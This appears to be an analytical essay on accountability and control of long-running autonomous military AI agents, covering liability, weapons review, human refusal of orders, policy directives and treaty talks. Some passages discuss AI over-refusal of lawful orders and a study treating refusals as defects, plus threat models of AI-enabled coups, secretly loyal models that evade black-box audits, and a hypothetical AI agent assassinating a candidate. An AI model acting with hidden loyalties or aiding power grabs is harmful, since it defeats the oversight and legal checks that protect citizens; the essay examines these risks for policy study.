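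Suing the manufacturer is difficult too, at least in America. The Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. After the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued both the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992, holding that the companies owed no duty of care to people at whom the military directs force in combat.

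The *Boyle* defence might fit AI agents poorly, since a general-purpose model isn't built to precise specifications the way a helicopter door is. But a ruling like the 1992 one would still protect the model's maker when the harm occurs in combat.

### What remains after weeks without an instruction?

States that have ratified Additional Protocol I must review new weapons to determine whether the law would forbid their use. The United States, which is not a party, conducts reviews under its own policy. A review can keep an unlawful weapon out of service and show who approved a lawful one, but it doesn't establish who is to blame when an operation goes wrong. Pouw and Pijpers ask in their Lieber Institute article whether such reviews are adequate for systems that may behave differently afterwards. The review would have to be repeated when the system changed, much as the expiring approvals in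 the previous section would have to be renewed.

If the agent shoots down the airliner on day 25, the legal routes fare quite differently.

| Route | What it requires | After weeks without a human instruction |
|---|---|---|
| War crime by an individual | Intent or, on a broader view, recklessness | Weak, unless someone deployed the agent unlawfully or knew it was unfit |
| Command responsibility | A crime by subordinates that the commander should have known about | Very weak, because software can't commit a crime |
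| Dereliction of duty | A service member who neglected a known duty | Strong if somebody had orders to keep checking |
| State responsibility | A breach of international law by the state's forces | Strong, because the agent still acts for the state |
| Weapons review | An assessment before use | Weak unless reviewers repeat it |
| Product liability | A defect that caused the harm | Largely blocked in combat, however long the agent has run |

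Commanders can be responsible for what an agent does long after their last instruction, because the law also covers failures to act. The duty of "constant care" for civilians continues throughout an operation. A commander who ignores the agent for 24 days is still making choices, and has had that long to notice a problem. If the agent had nearly shot down another airliner on day ten and the log recorded it, the commander would find it hard to claim surprise.

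This reasoning fails if the commander couldn't have checked the system, for example because jamming had cut the link or the log was too long to read. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) also warn that the parts of an agentic battle-management system can interact in ways that nobody programmed and distort the system's goals. Responsibility then depends on whether it was reasonable to deploy a system that nobody could check for so long, a decision usually made by people more senior than the officer on watch.

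### Why the nearest operator tends to get the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the person closest to it, even if that person had little control. The title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who absorbs the blame can protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

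One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts emphasised the pilots' errors, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such an emergency. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had detected her several seconds before the crash but failed to classify her correctly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had not been watching the road, and decided not to charge Uber.

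A few cases can show how this happens but not how often, and there are military counterexamples. The British inquiry into the Tornado that a Patriot shot down examined the software, the training and the missing equipment, as well as the crew's decision. After many mistaken American strikes, hardly anyone is seriously punished. Kumar notes that the United States imposed only minor discipline after its 2015 attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. At Minab, the more likely danger may be that nobody is blamed, but if somebody is, Article 92 makes a targeting officer the easiest person to prosecute.

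*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) proposes measuring an operator's contribution as the share of uncertainty about the outcomes that remains once one knows what the machine did. Suppose that software recommends striking 100 of 200 possible targets, and the officer strikes none of the others. Rejecting two of the 100 recommendations would make the officer's contribution about 7 per cent, and rejecting 20 would make it about 37 per cent.

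Investigators could use such a figure to question whether an officer's approval meant much. But it would be a poor basis for punishment, because an officer who rejected targets at random would score well, and one who carefully checked an excellent system and agreed with it would score close to zero.

### Logs, named owners and compensation

The Asser Institute thinks better decision logs would help investigators. For the base-defence agent, a useful log would record each instruction, the data and software version in use, every action, and any approval. At one step a minute, it would have about 36,000 entries by day 25. Investigators might learn from it that the agent moved sensors on day three, but not whether this led to the disaster three weeks later. A model's written explanation may not reflect what drove its choice. The log also helps only if somebody releases it. A blockchain, which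 the institute mentions as one option, could reveal tampering but couldn't force the release of records such as the Pentagon's unpublished Minab report.

Armed forces could also make a named officer responsible for each mission limit. One officer might answer for the list of protected sites and another for the rule on civil aircraft, and the force would record each handover. A dereliction charge requires a duty that the accused knew about, and this arrangement would give prosecutors one. But an officer who lacked either the time to check the limit or the power to stop the system could become an official scapegoat. If the agent caused terrible harm while staying within every limit, responsibility would return to the commander who judged the limits sufficient.

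If compensation did not require proof of fault, families would have to show only that a state's system caused the harm, and no one would need to establish who was at fault. States already accept this rule for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, the launching state must pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

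Enemies at war are much less likely to accept such a rule. The United States usually makes voluntary payments without admitting wrongdoing, and these can take years. In 1996, eight years after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians on board. A guaranteed payment would be faster, but it might do little to make units more careful if the money came from the national treasury.

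It also wouldn't give relatives the explanation that Sparrow thinks they deserve. One father, Zarei, searched morgues and hospitals for four days before finding the remains of his son Alí. He told the news agency EFE that he wants to know how and why a country with the best satellites attacked the school. He also wants President Trump to apologise and stand trial.

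## What changes when orders no longer need people to carry them out?

The people who carry out an order can sometimes prevent harm, whereas trials and compensation come only after it. A leader who wants to massacre villagers or storm a parliament needs many others to cooperate, and they may refuse, stall, tell outsiders or misunderstand. An autonomous operational system could replace many of them.

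### Soldiers who refused, and soldiers who didn't

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot supporting the operation, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked the group, then persuaded other pilots to fly the villagers to safety. He also reported the killing, and a commander ordered it to stop.

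In August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, resisted from the Russian parliament building while thousands of people stood outside. The plotters planned to storm the building with special forces, including the KGB's Alpha Group. Officers who had looked at the crowd warned of a bloodbath, the units refused to attack, and the coup collapsed the next day. Some plotters later denied that anyone had given a final order.

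Many soldiers do obey. In July 1942, a German police battalion received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland. Its commander offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. According to the historian Christopher Browning, about a dozen of nearly 500 men accepted at once, and others found ways to avoid shooting later that day. The battalion killed at least 1,500 people.

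Human refusal is an unreliable check. Most of the soldiers at My Lai, for example, didn't refuse. But the possibility of refusal has some value even when nobody refuses, because a leader who can't be sure that the troops will obey has a reason not to give the order.

| Response to an order | What people do | What a machine would need to do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Decline to attack, as in Moscow | A rule against some orders that its owner can't quietly remove |
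| Delay | Ask for written orders or wait for better information | A built-in waiting period |
| Report | Tell a superior, a court or a journalist | A channel to somebody outside the chain of command |
| Misunderstand | Do less than the leader wanted, sometimes on purpose | Nothing, but its misunderstandings wouldn't favour the victims |

Copies of one model are also a weaker check on orders than soldiers who each decide for themselves. If each of 100 soldiers has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is over 99 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If 100 identical agents have the same 5 per cent chance but always make the same choice, the chance that any of them refuses is still 5 per cent. The real gap is smaller because soldiers influence one another. One refusal may not stop an attack, but it can produce a witness.

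Soldiers who remain may also lose the information they need to refuse orders if AI systems filter what reaches their commanders. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) say they expect this filtering. The officers in Moscow could go and look at the crowd, but they might have attacked if they had relied on a system that labelled it an armed mob.

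### Could a small group take power with machines?

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize or keep power illegally. Their argument depends on machines being able to replace the people whose help a coup needs, a small group having privileged access to those machines, and the machines being loyal to that group rather than to the law. This loyalty could be secret or open, as with a system built to obey whoever heads an institution.

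The machines described in public can't yet replace an army, because holding a country means running prisons, roadblocks and power stations for years. But coup plotters need to replace only the people most likely to refuse. In Moscow, those people included a few hundred special forces troops, whose task would have taken hours. Machines are much closer to being able to assault one building than to occupy a country, and cyber agents might already be able to disrupt a parliament's communications.

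People who already govern have the easiest access to autonomous systems, because a president or defence minister can legally command them, while an outsider would have to take control of systems that belong to several services and contractors. Centralising drone forces, as the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would, may well make them more effective, but a plotter would then need fewer people to cooperate.

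A secret loyalty in the military's AI systems would be most useful to outsiders, such as an employee of an AI company who wants the systems to obey someone else. A sitting leader wouldn't need one, because systems that obey the chain of command would already follow the leader's orders. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that questioning models from outside mostly missed such loyalties, while checking the training data caught planted examples.

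The argument is therefore more convincing about leaders who refuse to give up power than about outsiders who seize it. For now, even those leaders would depend on the people who run ports, farms and hospitals, and those people could go on strike. Other armed units might also resist, using their own machines.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country might want its adversaries to keep people in control of their forces, since enemy soldiers can at least show compassion or disobey. This is a sensible aim for negotiations, but a government that fears its own soldiers' disobedience would have little reason to agree.

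### Would machines fight more lawfully?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that robots could behave more ethically in war than soldiers do. A robot doesn't panic, loot or avenge a dead friend. Because it has no life to protect, it can wait to see whether an approaching figure is armed. It could also record crimes by the soldiers beside it, which their comrades often don't report. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, only 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

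The argument that machines would commit fewer atrocities because they don't panic or seek revenge is strong for crimes that soldiers commit on their own initiative, but much weaker for crimes that leaders order, such as the killings at Józefów. The battalion didn't need panic or revenge to kill there, and a machine that simply followed its orders would have killed without the dozen refusals. Machines also make their own errors, such as when a Russian drone apparently picked out a propane tank in Zaporizhzhia. Whether machines would reduce atrocities overall depends on who gives the orders and whether the machines can refuse them.

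### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose AI agents that stay loyal to their users only within the law. Such an agent would refuse to follow an illegal order or to use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which follows the law only when breaking it would hurt its user.

*Law-Following AI* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical American president who is losing an election in 2032 and secretly orders a team of military AI cyber agents to kill the rival candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human hackers might refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent cannot be imprisoned, and legal immunities often protect the government that uses it.

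The proposal for law-following AI would put legal duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025) regards this as the proposal's central innovation in *The Law-Following AI Framework*. Programmers wouldn't have to translate every statute into code, since language models can already read laws and reason about them. In high-stakes government work, an agent would have to pass a test of lawfulness before being deployed. A legislature could also declare official acts by untested agents void.

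An agent would have to interpret the law, and its designers would have to decide how. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, ask whether an agent should follow a statute's wording or consider its purpose, and how strictly it should obey. Laws also differ between countries, which matters for an agent that works with allies. Military systems may act alongside allied ones, out of contact and faster than a commander can intervene (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026), in which case they can't consult a lawyer before acting.

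Coups make the law especially hard to interpret, because the plotters usually claim to be the lawful government. The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup included the vice-president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB. They said that Gorbachev was ill, while Yeltsin declared their orders illegal. A law-following agent in the KGB would have had to decide which side to believe. The special forces could refuse to attack without settling that question, because they could see what an attack would do to the crowd. An agent might therefore also need a simpler rule, such as never using force against unarmed crowds.

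Plotters could also divide an illegal plan into harmless-looking orders. One agent might close a road, another might cut a telephone exchange's power for "maintenance", and a third might move a prisoner. Each order could be lawful by itself, so somebody would have to check the whole plan.

Whoever can retrain or replace the model can remove its refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that makes military AI, treat refusals of legitimate military questions as a defect and want none. Their concern is reasonable, since soldiers have to ask about violence, but a model that never refuses can't provide the check that O'Keefe and colleagues want.

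Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its general-access models to behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have traditionally needed. It tells Claude to refuse to help with such a power grab, even if Anthropic makes the request. However, *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that the constitution doesn't govern the models the company supplied to the Pentagon, so this rule doesn't apply to them.

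An armed force could make its weapons' built-in refusals harder to remove by requiring a second body, such as a court or a legislature's inspectors, to approve any changes to them. The weapons would have to reject any version without a digital signature confirming that approval. This would work only if no single leader controlled the armed force, the second body and the people who build the weapons.

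An agent that can refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones by mistake. Suppose it receives 100,000 orders, ten of them unlawful, and refuses all ten along with 1 per cent of the lawful ones. It will refuse about 1,010 orders, 99 per cent of them mistakenly. Officers would soon demand an override. If the commander who gave the order can use it, that commander can also force through the unlawful orders the agent was meant to refuse. If nobody can override the agent, a mistaken refusal during a missile attack could kill everyone on the base, and identical agents might all make the same mistake at once.

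Human soldiers face a milder version of this problem. Military law generally lets them presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal, such as an order to shoot captive villagers. O'Keefe and colleagues would likewise let agents take some legal risks. The threshold for refusing could also depend on the task. If a system wrongly refuses to shoot down a drone, people may die within seconds, whereas wrongly refusing to detain a member of parliament usually just delays the detention by a few hours while somebody checks. Systems should therefore refuse most readily, and their refusals should be hardest to override, when they would be acting against their own country's citizens.

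Refusing is also much less than what Thompson did at My Lai. Under Anthropic's constitution, passive refusal never breaks Claude's absolute rules, but Claude may not undermine human oversight, even to prevent a catastrophe. A machine that threatened its own side's soldiers whenever it judged them to be criminals would be extremely dangerous if it was wrong. Reporting the order to an outside authority seems a better compromise, although somebody there would still have to be willing to act.

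### Police, borders and surveillance

Soldiers may usually attack enemy fighters even if they pose no immediate threat, but police may generally use lethal force only to protect life, and they need legal grounds to stop, search or detain someone. Matching a person to a profile is therefore a much weaker basis for action in policing than in battle. Automated systems already operate among civilians for months or years, but in the best-documented cases people still carry out most of the coercion.

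| System | What the machine decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras in many countries | Which vehicles were speeding | The limits and fines, and any appeal |
| Anduril's towers on the US–Mexico border | Whether a moving object is a person, a vehicle or an animal, and when to raise an alert | Whether to send agents and whom to detain |
| Robotic guns in the occupied West Bank, reported in 2022 | How to follow a target once it has one | When to fire tear gas, stun grenades or sponge-tipped bullets |
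| China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang | Whom to flag as suspicious | Whom to interrogate or detain |

The border towers come closest to an autonomous operational system in how long they run. They are solar-powered and scan continuously, so nobody has to watch a screen. Anduril had installed about 300 of them by 2024. But their decisions are narrow, and they apply the same software to each new object.

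The most troubling case is the Xinjiang platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and police questioning. According to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to "education and training", the government's term for its detention camps. Thousands of people had to cooperate to detain them, so needing people to carry out the orders offered little protection.

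The need for staff limits how many people a government can watch. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and a large network of informers for some 16 million people. Software that reads messages and tracks faces could do much of that work with far fewer employees, leaving fewer people who could defect or leak files. Some AI companies ban the use of their models for domestic surveillance, but a government can use other models.

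Whether police should use robots to kill is already disputed, even when a person controls the robot and chooses the target. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot that an officer steered. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in emergencies, then reversed the decision about a week later after public protests.

Automation can also leave a victim without a legal remedy. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a prisoner by withholding medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's sight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden for violating a constitutional right. If an AI agent ran the prison and tricked staff into withholding the medicine, there might be nobody to sue, because the agent isn't legally a person and the state may be immune.

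Even accurate enforcement can change what a law does. Participants in the workshop on law-following AI noted that people often resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Legislators may have written a rule expecting police to apply it rarely. A system that watches a border town all year could apply it every time someone breaks it, making the law much harsher without legislators voting to change it.

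### Does sparing soldiers make force more popular?

In a democracy, leaders also need voters to tolerate a war, and voters become less tolerant as their own soldiers die. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time US casualties grew tenfold. Replacing soldiers with machines might therefore remove a restraint on starting or continuing wars.

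Survey experiments about drones test part of this idea. Researchers typically describe a military operation to randomly chosen groups, vary the weapons or the expected casualties, and compare how much each group supports the operation. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, report that earlier studies found more support when weapons removed the risk of military casualties. They argue that these studies may exaggerate the effect, because leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict. People who read about drones may therefore imagine a different operation, perhaps a smaller one with an easier target.

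Suppose that in a survey experiment, 60 per cent of respondents support a drone strike and 50 per cent support a raid by troops. If six points of that ten-point gap come from respondents imagining an easier mission, sparing soldiers accounts for only four. Walsh and Schulzke ran a series of such experiments with Americans, and in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* they describe the effects of drones as "important but nuanced".

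Most of this research concerns the United States. Klein and co-authors surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany, but they too asked about drone strikes, which people normally control. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that surveys often find opposition to weapons that act alone, while American experiments find that support depends on the circumstances. Those experiments often describe the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval.

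On this evidence, sparing a country's own soldiers probably makes it somewhat easier to win public support for using force. The evidence is much less informative about a war that machines fight for months. Voters might still object to the cost, the civilian deaths or retaliation at home, but they might also hear less about the war because no soldiers would be writing to their families.

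## Which rules limit the delegation of force, and who sets them?

Soldiers who might refuse orders and voters who might object restrain leaders even without written rules. As machines take over more military work, written rules have to provide more of the restraint. Most existing rules on autonomous weapons are policies that defence ministries wrote for themselves and can rewrite.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

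The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, though many people think it does and the Pentagon has encouraged the belief. One Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "human judgment" means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer can exercise it by assessing an area, sending the weapon there and letting it pick its own targets. A 2018 US government paper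 quoted in the primer calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

The directive still requires a weapon to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand it and switch it off.

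Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before full development begins, and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent, though the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

### How the directive would treat a base-defence agent

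The exemptions matter a great deal for an autonomous operational system. For the agent that defends an air base for a month, the directive would apply roughly as follows.

| What the agent does | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Shoots down attacking drones while an officer can intervene | Yes | No, because supervised defence of a staffed base is exempt |
| Shoots them down when nobody can intervene | Yes | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives it |
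| Jams the drones' radio links | Yes | No, because this is non-lethal force against equipment |
| Moves unarmed patrol drones | No | No |
| Breaks into the computers guiding the attack | No, because cyber operations are excluded | No |
| Recommends a strike that an officer then orders | No, unless it is part of a weapon system | No |

The first exemption suits a gun like the Phalanx. It usefully requires that the officer be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which arguably excludes an agent that acts faster than its supervisor can react.

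However, the agent combines all these activities, while a reviewer going through the directive line by line would examine them separately. No line covers the decision to thin out the southern defences, although that decision could do more harm than any single shot. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need an update. For long-running agents, the update would have to cover both the weapons and the software that directs them.

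### A new doctrine and an overdue update

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the manual for how American forces decide what to strike. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished new version, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

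The chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise a particular weapon. The manual warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

Bloomberg's report appeared on the day the Pentagon announced Agent Network. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present, but it would also remain true if the Pentagon came to count very few decisions as critical.

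The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, had already given the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The memorandum also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition.

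The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no updated directive was public by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one privately. The law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about changes within 30 days, but not to tell the public. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex. For now the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules, but it may not show how strictly the Pentagon applies them.

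In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four of the ten said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, which is worrying for a system that changes in service. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But only three of the ten authorised posts in the office that teaches these principles were filled in February, so the problem is probably wider.

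Other recent changes also favour speed. In a September memo, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth asked lawyers to finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The Department of Homeland Security still forbids arrests and searches based solely on AI output. However, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now grant waivers even for prohibited uses, if the law and government-wide policy allow them.

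### What Congress might add

A law would be harder to change than a directive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the main provisions.

- People must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it, and it must have a fail-safe that allows manual control.
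- The system must give its controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of how it selected targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody may use AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The bill would also turn the directive's review process into law. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks unless people exercise appropriate judgment. That provision would cover agents used in headquarters, which the directive mostly doesn't cover.

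The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without specifying a level, so commanders would keep nearly all their current freedom to interpret it. The requirement for supervision is firmer but would be hard to meet when jamming cuts the link. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check the systems, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

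The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang wrote in the summer that it was unclear whether the Senate's provisions would pass Congress. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that a law establishing the central role of people in decisions to use force is "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference". Horowitz worries less about the update itself, because armed forces want weapons that work reliably. They do have that incentive, but a weapon that reliably does what its commander wants can still be used with too little supervision.

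### British and Chinese policy

British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets, Semafor reported in June 2026, citing the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". The same fear drives the speed race described earlier. The official may be right about adversaries, but that wouldn't mean British machines would choose targets well.

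Britain's published policy may allow more autonomy than the debate suggests. Since 2022 it has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase resembles the one in American policy, and ministers could permit a good deal of autonomy without rewording it.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines those weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the UN expert group, China listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons: they are lethal, no person intervenes at any point in their operation, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn and expand their abilities beyond what people expect. The base-defence agent has an off switch, so it would not fit this description.

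The same paper would accept weapons with a high degree of autonomy if they remain "always under human control", which includes people being able to suspend them at any time. China used the phrase again after Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Its account of the talks said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). If China still means what it meant by the phrase in 2022, a system that runs for a month could satisfy it.

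US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a stricter agreement that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks includes it, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

The position on nuclear weapons is somewhat firmer because Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Bessent's version would also cover a nuclear launch, but it remains one official's description of a conversation. Neither commitment is a treaty or includes a way to check compliance.

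### The treaty talks

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument, including the working description of autonomous weapons discussed in the first section. In October the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations. Most governments, 163 in all, supported it, but it doesn't oblige any of them to negotiate.

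The convention's members then held a review conference in November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, Anews reports. It could become a binding protocol or something weaker. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said this possibility was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity.

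The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and restricts the rest. Supporters of a ban doubt that machines can apply the rules on distinction and proportionality, and worry about who would be held responsible for mistakes. Guterres calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". A binding treaty would be harder to abandon than Directive 3000.09, which a president can order the Pentagon to rewrite within 90 days.

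The United States doesn't support a ban on autonomous weapons. In a 2018 paper, it argued that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. American officials have said that the country may have to build such weapons if its competitors do. In 2023 the United States issued a non-binding declaration on responsible military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. Both countries voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025.

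The American argument is a good one against banning every autonomous weapon, since such a ban could cover a ship's last defence against missiles. It is much weaker against the ICRC's proposal, which would keep such defences legal within limits. Russia is right that an indiscriminate attack is already illegal, whether a person or a machine carries it out. But existing law doesn't specify how long a commander may let a weapon choose targets without checking on it, so each state can decide for itself.

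The convention works by consensus, which gives every member a veto, including those that oppose binding rules. Governments that want a stronger treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That ban reduced the use of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn since 2025 because they fear Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also fail to attract the major military powers and lose members that feel threatened, particularly as compliance would be hard to verify.

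### Would the proposed limits reach a system that runs for a month?

In 2023 the expert group recommended limits on the types of target a system can engage and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are sensible for a loitering munition but harder to apply to an agent that directs many weapons.

Duration is the clearest example. In the earlier calculation, keeping a drone with a one-hour battery over a distant spot for ten days took 720 flights. If those drones were armed and a treaty limited each weapon to one hour, every flight would comply even though the agent directing them ran for ten days. The directive's time requirement has a similar weakness because it applies to individual engagements, so an agent could complete 5,000 of them in a month, each within a few seconds, without reaching a limit.

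A duration limit would therefore have to apply to the agent's permission to use force. If that permission expired every 12 hours, a commander would have to renew it 59 times in 30 days. The renewals would be useful only if the commander received new information each time and could reasonably refuse.

Limits on area work well for a fixed base, and ordinary software can enforce them. They are less useful for a fleet, because the permitted area would have to move with it, and they have little meaning in a computer network. Limits on targets could do a lot to protect civilians. A rule that allowed attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as missiles and attack drones, would permit most of what the base-defence agent does and forbid a drone that looks for propane tanks.

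None of these limits would have stopped the system in the strait from withdrawing a convoy's scout drone, because that decision involved no target. To cover that decision, a rule would have to apply to changes that expose people to danger as well as to the use of weapons.

Whether an agent in a headquarters counts as an autonomous weapon depends on how it connects to the weapons. The UN's working description includes weapons that operate together, so an agent and its launchers seem to fit if the agent sends firing orders directly to them. A government could object that the agent is only software and each launcher just follows orders, so the final text should name the software that selects the targets.

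The description does not cover Maven, Lavender or any agent that only plans, because an officer still approves each strike. Some of these systems may need rules more urgently than an interceptor does, but those rules would have to come from another source.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to set some of the limits itself. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers must allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to permit the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

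Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over future uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model into an autonomous weapon.

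On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. This label lets the government bar a company's products from its own work and that of its contractors. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the decision under each law in a different court.

The courts reached opposite results, partly because the two designations rest on different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026),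 the majority held that the law behind the second designation doesn't require the supplier to have bad intentions, though the dissenting judge thought it does.

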